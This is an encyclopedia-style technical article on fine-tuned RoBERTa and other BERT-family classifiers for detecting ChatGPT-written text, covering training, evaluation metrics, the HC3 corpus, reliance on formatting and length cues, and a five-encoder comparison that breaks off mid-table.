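# Fine-tuned RoBERTa and BERT-family classifiers for detecting ChatGPT-written text

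## ChatGPT detection as a classification task

ChatGPT detection is the task of deciding, from the words of a text alone, whether a person or OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT wrote it. It is part of the wider problem of detecting machine-generated text. The survey *Machine Generated Text* (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2022) defines such text as text in a human language that a machine has produced, modified or extended, and lists abuses that create a demand for detection, including phishing, disinformation, fake product reviews and academic dishonesty.

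A common way to build a detector is to start from an encoder, a pretrained neural network that turns text into vectors of numbers. Researchers take an encoder such as Google's BERT or Facebook's RoBERTa and adjust its weights on thousands of texts labelled "human" or "ChatGPT" until it separates the two. The resulting classifiers are far smaller than the chatbots whose output they classify. They tend to score very well on text that resembles their training data but can do much worse on other text, and a good deal of the research concerns that gap.

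The survey's definition is broader than most of these classifiers can represent. It counts an essay that a student wrote and ChatGPT polished as machine-generated, but a detector with two labels must label that essay either human-written or machine-generated.

### From a text to a label

A detector is a function *f* that takes a text *x* and returns the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that a machine wrote *x*. The text is labeled machine-written if this probability is at or above a chosen threshold, and human-written otherwise. Hugging Face's *RoBERTa Base OpenAI Detector*, the documentation page for a detector that OpenAI built in 2019, gives an example in which the detector labels a short greeting and a question about whether the content is AI-generated as "Real", with a score of 0.80. The estimated probability that a machine wrote the text is therefore 0.20, so it would be labeled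 human-written at a threshold of 0.5 but machine-written at a threshold of 0.1.

Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold score above which it labels text as machine-written. With a higher threshold, the detector mislabels less human writing but misses more machine text. Texts that score 0.8 are machine-written eight times in ten only if the detector is well calibrated, which is not guaranteed.

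Detectors that need no training instead run the text through a language model and score how predictable its words are, because generators tend to pick words that such models rate as highly probable. *AEyeDE* (2026) describes one such score, the average rank of the text's tokens in the model's ordering of possible next tokens. A low average suggests that a machine wrote the text.

### The encoder and the classification head

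*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the design that these detectors share. The encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. In the smaller of the two BERT models, each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers that encodes its identity and position, and twelve layers then update every vector in turn. In each layer, self-attention adds to each token's vector a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the other tokens, on both sides. GPT models use a similar mechanism, but each token draws only on the tokens before it, because the model is built to predict the next one. The encoder's final vectors, one per token, are called embeddings, and they depend on context. For example, the word "fine" gets one embedding in a sentence about health and another in a sentence about hair.

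A detector needs one vector for the whole text. BERT adds a special marker to the start of every input, and the marker passes through the layers like any other token. The marker's final vector serves as a summary of the text.

On top sits the classification head, a small grid of weights with one row per label. For two labels and a summary vector of 768 numbers, that makes 1,536 weights. Multiplying the grid by the summary vector gives two raw scores, *h* for human and *m* for machine, and a function called softmax converts them into a probability:

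*f*(*x*) = exp(*m*) / (exp(*h*) + exp(*m*))

Training compares this output with the true label. The penalty for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the updates. Fine-tuning updates the head and all the encoder's weights, whereas training with a frozen encoder updates only the head. The training recipe has changed little since 2018. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 texts and three passes over the data for their main set of language tasks, and Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same settings for detectors in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*.

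The encoder learns from a large body of unlabelled text before anyone trains it to detect anything. BERT's main exercise was filling in blanks. The training program picked 15% of the tokens at random, and the model had to predict them from the words on both sides. The program replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a blank, swapped 10% for random words and left 10% unchanged, so that the model would also be used to text without blanks, like the real texts it would see later. In a second exercise, the model predicted whether one passage really followed another. Neither exercise involves authorship, but the hope is that a network good at judging which words fit a context already has most of what a detector needs, and that a few thousand labelled examples can supply the rest.

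*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture and fill-in-the-blank task but dropped its passage-order task. It also trained for longer in bigger batches, chose new blanks each time a text was repeated, and increased the training data from 16 to more than 160 gigabytes. RoBERTa beat BERT on standard language benchmarks. Dropping the passage-order task matters for detectors because that task pretrained BERT's summary vector. Even with that pretraining, Devlin and colleagues warned that the vector was not a meaningful representation of a sentence without fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, no task trains the vector at the front of the text directly until fine-tuning.

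Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) built a smaller version of BERT in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. They kept every second layer and trained the smaller model to reproduce the full model's output probabilities, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's score on a standard set of language tasks and ran 60% faster.

Four sizes come up repeatedly in work on detection:

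| Encoder | Layers | Length of each vector | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 768 | about 66 million |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | about 110 million |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 768 | about 125 million |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 1,024 | about 355 million |

The 15 million extra parameters in RoBERTa-base come from its larger vocabulary of about 50,000 entries.

BERT and RoBERTa read at most 512 tokens at once, or roughly 360 English words by OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 70 words. This is shorter than a typical student essay. Most detectors cut off any text past this limit, so, as Shen and colleagues point out, a text that begins with 512 human-written tokens and continues with machine output would be judged only on its opening. A detector can instead score several sections separately and combine the results, but this takes more computation.

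### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector labels 1,000 machine-written and 1,000 human-written texts, with these invented results:

| | Labelled machine | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 900 | 100 |
| Human-written | 50 | 950 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly, here 1,850 of 2,000, or 92.5%. Precision is the share of machine labels that are correct, 900 of 950, or 94.7%. Recall, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of machine-written texts that the detector catches, 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly labels as machine-written, 50 of 1,000, or 5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.947 × 0.9 / (0.947 + 0.9), or 0.923. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a detector needs both high precision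 and high recall to get a high F1.

Some of these metrics depend on the mix of ChatGPT and human texts. If the same detector is run on 1,000 essays, of which ChatGPT wrote only 100, it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 human essays. Its precision drops from 94.7% to 67%, so a third of the essays it flags are human-written. Accuracy also depends on the mix, and *Glimpse* (2024) notes that it works well only when the two classes are of equal size. Recall and FPR do not change with the mix because each is calculated from a single class.

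All of the figures so far also depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 means human texts tend to get the higher scores.

AUROC is a fair summary of how well a detector ranks texts, but a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most or all machine-written texts at a low false positive rate. If 15 of 1,000 human texts score above every machine-written text and the other 985 score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.985. Yet any threshold that flags at most 10 of the human texts is higher than every machine-written text's score, so the detector catches nothing. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language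 Models* (2024) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught fewer than 20% of machine-written texts on one task at a false positive rate of 1%.

For this reason, many recent studies report TPR at 1% FPR. They set the threshold so that 1% of human texts are labeled as machine-written, then measure the share of machine texts above it. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, uses this as its primary measure and AUROC as its secondary one because false accusations cause harm, including to people who write in English as a second language. Even at 1% FPR, a university that checks 20,000 honest essays a year would flag 200 of them. The measure also assumes that the threshold suits the texts being checked, but one tuned on news articles may wrongly flag far more than 1% of student essays.

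The meaning of each of these measures depends on where the test texts come from. An in-domain score comes from held-out texts with the same domains (subjects and sources) and generators as the training data. A transfer score comes from texts whose domain, prompt or generator was not in the training data. For example, a detector trained on Reddit answers by GPT-3.5 gets an in-domain score on other Reddit answers by GPT-3.5, and a transfer score on scientific abstracts or on Reddit answers by another model. Researchers have used HC3, an early corpus of human and ChatGPT answers, for both kinds of test.

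### OpenAI's detector for GPT-2

The method is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. It withheld that version until November out of concern about misuse such as fake news and impersonation, and released a detector with it.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI attempt to detect GPT-2 text with a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs. Its accuracy depended on the size of the generator and on the sampling method, the rule for picking each next token. When GPT-2 drew from its full range of probabilities (temperature 1), the classifier was right 88% of the time on the smallest version and 74% on the largest. When GPT-2 could pick only from the 40 likeliest tokens (Top-K 40), the figures were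 97% and 93%. A detector that needed no training, and instead set a threshold on the total probability of the text, was less accurate, at 83% to 85% on the Top-K output.

OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large to distinguish the output of the largest GPT-2 model from WebText, the collection of web pages it had used to train GPT-2. These detectors reached about 95% accuracy. RoBERTa also consistently outperformed a fine-tuned GPT-2 of equal size. This ran against an earlier claim, made about the news generator GROVER, that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself. Solaiman and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may do better because it reads text in both directions. Accuracy rose with text length, passing 90% at around 100 tokens, and training on excerpts of random length improved accuracy on short texts.

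To test transfer, the team trained RoBERTa-large on texts from each of four sizes of GPT-2 under each of three sampling methods, then tested every detector on all twelve combinations, using 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts of 510 tokens each. A detector trained on the largest model's Top-K output scored about 99% on Top-K output but about 50%, or chance level, on temperature-1 output from the same generators. Training on nucleus sampling, which draws from a variable-sized set of the likeliest tokens, gave a much more reliable detector that scored between 94% and 97% in all twelve tests. Detectors also transferred better from larger GPT-2 models to smaller ones than the other way round. According to the notes for OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector*, the public version was trained on a mixture of temperature-1 and nucleus output to help it generalize across sampling methods.

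In its release post, OpenAI called 95% "not high enough accuracy for standalone detection" and recommended combining the detector with human judgment and metadata (information about a text other than its wording). This caution was reasonable, because a detector with 95% accuracy would wrongly flag 5% of human-written texts if its error rate were the same for both classes.

The detector outlived GPT-2 all the same. Microsoft's *roberta-base-openai-detector*, a page in its model catalogue, lists it as generally available, and Hugging Face felt the need to warn users against accusing undergraduates of misconduct on the strength of its verdicts on ChatGPT text. It also became a standard point of comparison in research. In July 2026 Shen and colleagues ran it, without further training, on four newer benchmarks:

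| Benchmark | Texts | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | peer reviews, 5 generators | 0.605 | 11.3% |
| MAGE | 10 domains, 27 generators | 0.725 | 19.7% |
| FAID | academic writing, 4 families of generators | 0.459 | 1.1% |
| MIRAGE | 5 domains, 17 generators | 0.511 | 2.9% |

A detector that assigned scores at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 and catch 1% of machine-written texts at 1% FPR. The old detector did no better than this on FAID and barely better on MIRAGE. It did best on MAGE, which Shen and colleagues attribute to that dataset's inclusion of generators from GPT-2's era.

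These numbers are weak evidence about RoBERTa itself, because the detector was trained to recognize GPT-2 output and the newer benchmarks mostly contain other text. This is easy to miss because the "RoBERTa" baseline in the MIRAGE paper is the 2019 detector with no further training. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a new RoBERTa-large detector on 500 human texts and GPT-3.5-polished versions of them, it reached an AUROC of 0.963 on MIRAGE, compared with 0.515 for OpenAI's detector of the same size.

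## Fine-tuning RoBERTa on human and ChatGPT answers

By January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Guo, Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect its answers. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) describes the detector and its training data, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3). They used the standard procedure for a fine-tuned detector, and later researchers trained several other encoders on the same corpus.

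### The HC3 corpus

HC3 pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Most of the human answers come from existing question-answering datasets. The rest are Wikipedia descriptions of concepts, each treated as the answer to a request to explain that concept. ChatGPT was available only through its website, so the team entered the questions there using automation tools. They started a new conversation for each question because earlier exchanges can influence an answer. For questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, they added the forum's name to the end of each one to get answers in the same simple style.

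The English part has five sources:

| Source | Questions | Human answers | ChatGPT answers | Mean words, human | Mean words, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (Explain Like I'm Five) | 17,112 | 51,336 | 16,660 | 134 | 195 |
| Finance | 3,933 | 3,933 | 4,503 | 202 | 226 |
| Medicine | 1,248 | 1,248 | 1,337 | 93 | 210 |
| WikiQA (short factual questions) | 1,187 | 1,187 | 3,561 | 35 | 132 |
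| Wikipedia (computer science) | 842 | 842 | 842 | 229 | 208 |
| All | 24,322 | 58,546 | 26,903 | 143 | 198 |

A Chinese part adds 12,853 questions from seven sources.

Because both classes answer the same questions, a detector cannot do well just by recognizing the topic. But the pairing does not control for other differences, such as length. ChatGPT's answers are longer in four of the five English sources, and almost four times as long in WikiQA. The human answers are also unevenly sourced, with 88% coming from Reddit.

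Guo and colleagues also tested people on a sample of the answers. Eight frequent users of ChatGPT, shown one answer at a time, recognized 81% of ChatGPT's English answers. Nine people who had never heard of ChatGPT recognized 48%.

### One training step

Each answer is labelled *y* = 0 if a human wrote it and *y* = 1 if ChatGPT did. The tokenizer splits the answer into tokens and replaces each with its number in RoBERTa's vocabulary. *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes several examples from HC3, among them the human sentence "Same thing for best sellers .", which becomes 0, 42271, 631, 13, 275, 12649, 479, 2. The 0 and the 2 mark the start and end of the text, 631 stands for "thing", and 479 stands for a full stop with a space before it. A full stop without the space is 4. This difference matters because the extra space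 is in the corpus itself.

The training program groups 32 answers into a batch and pads the shorter ones to a common length. The encoder and classification head then compute each answer's raw scores *h* and *m* and the estimated probability *f*(*x*) that ChatGPT wrote it.

The loss for the batch is the average, over its *N* answers, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave the correct label. With labels of 0 and 1, this cross-entropy loss is:

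*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [ *y* log *f*(*x*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *f*(*x*)) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any answer: the first for a ChatGPT answer, and the second for a human one.

Suppose the detector gives a ChatGPT answer the raw scores *h* = 4 and *m* = −1. Then *f*(*x*) is about 0.0067, meaning that the detector assigns a probability of more than 99% to a person having written it, and the answer's loss is about 5.0. If the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each of the other 31 answers in the batch, each has a loss of about 0.01. The average loss for the batch is then 0.17, and this one mistake accounts for 94% of it.

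Next, the program computes a gradient for every weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For a single answer, the gradient with respect to the raw score *m* is *f*(*x*) − *y*. It is −0.993 for the mistake above and −0.01 for a ChatGPT answer to which the detector correctly gave a probability of 0.99. The program works backward from the raw scores through the head and all twelve layers, so the mistake affects the updates to the whole encoder.

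Guo and colleagues used an optimizer called AdamW to turn gradients into weight changes. For each weight *w* with gradient *g*, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient, *a*, and a running average of its square, *b*. With the usual default constants, step number *t* is:

*a* ← 0.9*a* + 0.1*g*

*b* ← 0.999*b* + 0.001*g*²

*w* ← *w* − *η* · *â* / (√*b̂* + *ε*) − *ηλw*

Here *η* is the learning rate, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term shrinks each weight slightly, by an amount that depends on the weight decay *λ*. Both averages start at zero, so AdamW corrects them with *â* = *a*/(1 − 0.9^*t*) and *b̂* = *b*/(1 − 0.999^*t*).

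At the first step, *â* equals *g* and √*b̂* equals the size of *g*, so their ratio is 1 or −1. Every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. Later, a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less, because the running average of its gradient stays near zero.

The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32, making one pass over the English data and two over the Chinese. One pass over all 85,449 English answers would take about 2,670 updates, so a weight could move by roughly 0.13 in total even if every update pushed it in the same direction. The code that Tian and colleagues released for HC3 uses the same batch size and learning rate. It cuts texts off at 512 tokens and sets the weight decay to zero, and one pass took about half an hour on a single V100 graphics card.

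### Six versions of the data

Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether their detector could classify single sentences, and whether it relied on obvious giveaways. They collected telltale phrases for both classes, such as "AI assistant" and "I'm sorry to hear that" for ChatGPT and "Hmm" and "Nope" for people. They made a filtered copy of the corpus by deleting every sentence that contained one of them. They prepared both the raw and the filtered copy as full answers, as single sentences, and as a mix of the two. Each sentence kept the label of the answer it came from.

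They trained a detector on each of the six versions and tested it on all six. The English F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Trained on | Raw full | Raw sentences | Raw mix | Filtered full | Filtered sentences | Filtered mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw full | 99.82 | 81.89 | 84.67 | 99.72 | 81.00 | 84.07 |
| Raw sentences | 99.40 | 98.43 | 98.56 | 99.24 | 98.47 | 98.59 |
| Raw mix | 99.44 | 98.31 | 98.47 | 99.32 | 98.37 | 98.51 |
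| Filtered full | 99.82 | 87.17 | 89.05 | 99.79 | 86.60 | 88.67 |
| Filtered sentences | 96.97 | 97.22 | 97.19 | 99.09 | 98.43 | 98.53 |
| Filtered mix | 96.28 | 96.43 | 96.41 | 99.45 | 98.37 | 98.53 |

A detector trained on full answers scores 99.82 on other full answers but 81.89 on single sentences. A detector trained on sentences scores 98.43 on sentences and does almost as well as the first detector on full answers, at 99.40. The Chinese results have the same pattern. The detector trained on full answers scores 98.79 on full answers and 83.64 on sentences, and training on sentences raises the sentence score to 95.75.

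Guo and colleagues conclude that sentences are harder to classify than full answers, and that training on the harder task prepares a detector for the easier one. This is plausible, since a full answer is made of sentences and each one gives the detector another chance to find a cue. But splitting answers into sentences also produces many more training examples, so a detector trained on sentences gets many more updates in its single pass through the data. The experiment does not separate the effect of the harder task from the effect of the extra updates.

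The paper calls a test on a different version of the data "out-of-distribution", and concludes that RoBERTa handles such cases well because its F1 never varied by more than 19 points. This claim is too strong, because the questions come from the same five sources in every version and the generator is always ChatGPT with the same prompts. The grid therefore measures sensitivity to text length and filtering, but not transfer to new domains or generators. *HC3 Plus* (2023) found that RoBERTa trained on HC3 did poorly even on ChatGPT's own text when the task changed to translating, summarizing or paraphrasing.

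The in-domain scores may also be slightly too high, because answers to the same question could have ended up in both the training and test sets. The paper does not explain how the team split the answers, and the Reddit questions have three human answers each on average. Some questions also appear more than once, and *Detecting the Machine* (2026) kept 23,363 English questions after removing exact repeats.

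### A four-number baseline

For comparison, Guo and colleagues built a much simpler detector from an earlier tool called GLTR. It runs the answer through the small version of GPT-2, which ranks every possible next token by probability. The detector counts how many of the answer's tokens ranked 1–10, 11–100, 101–1,000, and lower. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, then classifies the answer from those four counts.

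| Trained on | Tested on | RoBERTa F1 | GLTR F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | Full answers | 99.82 | 98.26 |
| Full answers | Sentences | 81.89 | 71.58 |
| Sentences | Sentences | 98.43 | 88.18 |
| Sentences | Full answers | 99.40 | 86.26 |

On full answers, RoBERTa, with its 125 million weights, scores only 1.56 points higher than a classifier that uses four counts. HC3's full answers are therefore easy to classify as human or ChatGPT, and a score above 99 on them is weak evidence of how well a detector would do on harder text. On single sentences, RoBERTa's advantage grows to about ten points.

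The four counts add up to the length of the text, so the logistic regression can also use the answer's length. This may explain part of GLTR's sharp drop in performance when training and test texts differ in length.

### Adding the question

On a question-and-answer website, a detector can use the question as well as the answer. RoBERTa accepts pairs of texts joined by a separator token, so Guo and colleagues trained a second detector on questions paired with full answers. On full answers the question made little difference, at most about one point in either direction. On raw single sentences the results depended on the language:

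| Trained on full answers | Answer only, F1 | Question and answer, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English, raw | 81.89 | 92.68 |
| English, filtered | 87.17 | 96.14 |
| Chinese, raw | 83.64 | 80.56 |
| Chinese, filtered | 91.04 | 92.10 |

The paper concludes that the question-and-answer detector is generally more effective. The English results support this, with scores about nine to eleven points higher, but in Chinese the detector scored three points lower in one case and one point higher in the other.

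The group published both detectors under the name Hello-SimpleAI. According to its notes, the answer-only detector was trained on a mix of full answers and sentences from all of HC3, with nothing held out. The scores in the paper therefore come from similar detectors, not the published one.

### What the detector relies on

Filtering barely changed the score on full answers, which went from 99.82 to 99.79. Guo and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa "is not affected by indicating words". The result shows that the detector can classify full HC3 answers without these phrases, but other results in the same grid suggest that the phrases do affect what it learns. Training on filtered rather than raw full answers raised its score on raw sentences from 81.89 to 87.17. Training on filtered rather than raw sentences lowered its score on raw full answers from 99.40 to 96.97.

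The result is harder to interpret because the filter deletes whole sentences, which shortens some of the training answers as well as removing phrases. Training on shorter texts could by itself improve detection of individual sentences.

The filter also covers only listed cues, and Tian and colleagues found an unlisted one. Many human answers in HC3 have an extra space before punctuation marks, and ChatGPT's do not. They tried a rule that labels a sentence human if it contains token 479, the full stop with a space before it, and ChatGPT otherwise. This rule got an F1 of 82.12 on HC3's sentences, slightly better than the 81.89 that Guo and colleagues reported for RoBERTa trained on full answers.

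Tian and colleagues' training code removes these spaces. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on full answers three times with different random seeds, and it averaged 97.42 on full answers and 58.60 on sentences (standard deviation 10.53). The drop from 81.89 to 58.60 is good evidence that the original detector benefited from the spacing, although other differences between the two teams' training runs could explain part of it. Tian and colleagues did not train a detector on sentences alone, so it is unclear how much of the 98.43 would remain after the same cleaning.

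Formatting cues other than extra spaces also matter. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested the published HC3 detector on scientific texts, changing the layout but none of the words. They gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks, double spaces, curly quotes and dashes typical of human-written abstracts in the same dataset. As a control, they applied the layout typical of machine-written abstracts in the same way.

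In three sets of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, giving the machine-written ones the human layout reversed 42% to 58% of the detector's correct "machine" labels, beyond the control. The detector had correctly labeled only 32% to 44% of these abstracts before the layout change, so those percentages apply to a minority of them. Across all the machine-written abstracts, the average machine score fell by 0.20 to 0.27 more than in the control. Giving human abstracts the machine layout reversed at most 2% of correct labels.

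RoBERTa can detect such cues because its tokenizer preserves line breaks and repeated spaces, which the tokenizer of DeBERTa-v3, a later encoder, discards. Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned both encoders on one of the arXiv sets, and on held-out abstracts RoBERTa got an F1 of 0.996 and DeBERTa-v3 got 0.687. A logistic regression that used no words, only surface features such as the rate of line breaks, got 0.995. RoBERTa's score on this set therefore probably reflects how the abstracts were collected more than who wrote them.

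### Text length

Some short texts may contain no evidence of who wrote them. Tian and colleagues cite a question about the date of American Independence Day, which a person and ChatGPT answered in nearly identical single sentences. Sentences in HC3 have a median length of 22 tokens. Longer texts are usually easier to classify, and *SOGPTSpotter* (2026) reports that every detector it tested on Stack Overflow answers improved as answer length increased from under 50 tokens to over 300.

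But detectors can still work on short texts if they train on texts of the same length. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports results for RoBERTa trained separately at each of several lengths on arXiv text. Its AUROC was 0.874 at 25 characters (about four or five words), 0.904 at 75 and 0.999 at 200. The scores did not rise steadily, with 0.969 at 100 characters and 0.926 at 125, so small differences mean little.

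Detectors trained only on long texts do worse on short ones. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on student essays and tested it on essays from other collections, cut from about 300 words to as few as 50. AUROC and TPR at 5% FPR both fell as the essays got shorter. RoBERTa's scores fell less than those of three other detectors but were still poor at the shortest lengths.

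A detector can also learn to use length as a cue. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on human and machine text in Kazakh. At its default threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length and 24.4% when they were cut to their first 50 words. In the benchmark, 18.5% of machine texts but only 0.5% of human texts had fewer than 120 words, and Ozaman attributes the extra false positives partly to this imbalance. With the threshold set to flag 1% of full-length human passages in a separate sample, the detector flagged only 1.0% of the 50-word human excerpts, but it also caught less machine text.

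HC3 has the opposite imbalance, because ChatGPT's answers are usually longer than the human ones. A detector trained on it might therefore learn to treat short texts as human. The results on WikiQA, where the length gap is largest, are consistent with this. The detector trained on filtered full answers got an F1 of 98.60 for ChatGPT's full answers but only 26.78 for its individual sentences, the largest drop of any English source. This is only weak evidence for the length explanation, because a low F1 can result from missing ChatGPT's sentences or from wrongly flagging human ones.

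The choice of threshold becomes a problem even for detectors that need no training. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, analyzed detectors that average a score over all the tokens in a text. An average over fewer tokens varies more, so more human texts end up above a fixed threshold by chance. Suppose the threshold gives a false positive rate of *α* for texts of *n*₀ tokens, and the average human score does not depend on length. The rate for texts of *n* tokens is then:

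FPR(*n*) = 1 − Φ(*z* √(*n*/*n*₀))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ(*z*) = 1 − *α*. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens will flag about 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

Janga and Zhan tested this on real detectors with a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens. Binoculars flagged 29.4% of human texts at 10 tokens. Another detector, based on the total probability of the text, flagged only 1.0%, because human texts also get lower average scores when they are short. The formula does not apply directly to a fine-tuned classifier, which does not average separate token scores, but Ozaman's results show that a fixed threshold can fail for these classifiers too.

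Tian and colleagues tried to make RoBERTa work at all lengths with two changes to its training. First, they deleted each sentence of a training answer with a probability of 25%, so the detector trained on texts of many lengths. Second, they added a loss term that treats short ChatGPT texts as partly unlabelled, since some of them could just as well be human. With the extra spaces removed, the average F1 scores on HC3 were:

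| Training method | Full answers | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 97.42 | 58.60 |
| Sentence deletion only | 96.42 | 82.76 |
| New loss only | 97.48 | 45.30 |
| Both | 98.40 | 85.31 |

Most of the improvement on sentences came from deleting sentences, the simpler of the two changes. Adding the new loss raised the sentence score by another 2.6 points, but scores with deletion alone varied by about that much between runs.

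## Five BERT-family encoders compared

The method that Guo and colleagues used with RoBERTa works with any encoder that produces a summary vector. In *Detecting the Machine* (March 2026), Baidya, Baidya and Chawla applied it to BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3. All five detectors ranked held-out HC3 answers almost perfectly. Their results differed more on answers from another generator, partly because the usual threshold of 0.5 no longer worked.

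### How the encoders differ

The five encoders share BERT's basic design and differ mainly in their pretraining.

| Encoder | Pretraining task | Layers | Vocabulary | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fill in blanks, judge passage order | 12 | about 30,000 | 110 million |
| RoBERTa | Fill in blanks | 12 | about 50,000 | 125 million |
| DistilBERT | Fill in blanks, imitate BERT | 6 | about 30,000 | 66 million |
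| ELECTRA | Spot replaced words | 12 | about 30,000 | 110 million |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Spot replaced words | 12 | 128,000 | 184 million |

RoBERTa's tokenizer discards less of a text than BERT's. The benchmark used the uncased version of BERT, which converts text to lower case and always separates punctuation from words. Liu and colleagues gave RoBERTa a byte-level vocabulary and skipped such preprocessing, so its tokens keep capital letters and spaces. These details provide more evidence about who wrote a text, but also more chances for RoBERTa to learn accidental features of a dataset.

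If detection depends mostly on surface cues such as word choice and punctuation, the layers missing from DistilBERT should cost little.

ELECTRA has BERT's architecture but a different training task, called replaced token detection (Clark, Luong and colleagues, *ELECTRA*, 2020). The training program blanks out 15% of the tokens, and a small helper model fills each blank with a plausible guess. ELECTRA then judges whether each token is original or replaced. In "The committee approved the budget", the helper might put "discussed" where "approved" was. ELECTRA learns from every token, while BERT learns only from the 15% it must predict. With the same computation, ELECTRA averaged 85.1 on a standard set of language tasks, compared with 82.2 for BERT.

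ELECTRA's pretraining partly resembles detection, because it teaches ELECTRA to tell people's words from a model's. But the helper model used in pretraining changes only scattered words in human sentences, while ChatGPT writes every word of an answer and rarely picks one that looks out of place.

He, Gao and Chen (2021), in *DeBERTaV3*, combined ELECTRA's exercise with a different kind of attention. Switching to that exercise raised their base model's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another from 86.3% to 88.8%. The attention mechanism, which DeBERTa-v3 inherits from the original DeBERTa, keeps a word's content separate from its position. BERT adds the two together at the start, so each attention score mixes them. In DeBERTa, the score that decides how much token *i* draws on token *j* is a sum of three parts, leaving out a scaling constant:

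score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ + *q*ᵢ · *K*(*j* − *i*) + *Q*(*i* − *j*) · *k*ⱼ

Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ come from the content of the two tokens, and *K* and *Q* are learned vectors for the distance between them. The first term depends on the content of both tokens, and each of the other two combines one token's content with the distance.

Rehman and Islam (2026), in *DeBERTa-Sentinel*, argue that DeBERTa's attention mechanism should help detection because chatbots put hedging phrases and topic sentences in predictable places. This is plausible, but they did not test the mechanism separately from DeBERTa's other features. DeBERTa-v3 has 59 million more parameters than RoBERTa, practically all of them due to its larger vocabulary rather than a deeper network.

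### The benchmark's data and results

The team used two datasets. From HC3, they kept one human and one ChatGPT answer per question. For the second, they took 15,000 questions with human answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5) and used the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct to generate answers of at most 150 tokens to the same questions.

They then paired each human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20% of the human answer's, so that a detector could not succeed by treating long answers as machine-written.

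Matching left 46,210 of the 46,726 HC3 texts and 28,578 of the 30,000 ELI5 texts. The HC3 total is surprisingly high, because ChatGPT's answers there are much longer on average than the human ones, and one-to-one matching should have removed far more than 1% of the texts. The paper does not say whether one machine answer could be matched to several human ones. If it could, copies of an answer may have ended up in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the in-domain scores.

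Each encoder made one pass over 80% of a dataset, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The team tested every detector on the held-out 20% of both datasets. Each cell gives AUROC, then accuracy at a threshold of 0.5:

| Encoder | HC3 to HC3 | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9947, 90.4% | 0.949, 84.0% | 0.9943, 93.9% | 0.908, 85.5% |
| RoBERTa | 0.9994, 96.8% | 0.974, 79.7% | 0.9998, 96.5% | 0.966, 90.5% |
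| DistilBERT | 0.9968, 95.0% | 0.958, 88.4% | 0.9983, 96.9% | 0.931, 87.0% |
| ELECTRA | 0.9972, 86.4% | 0.960, 84.9% | 0.9975, 96.1% | 0.932, 87.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.9913, 88.9% | 0.876, 57.3% | 0.9530, 77.9% | 0.889, 77.5% |

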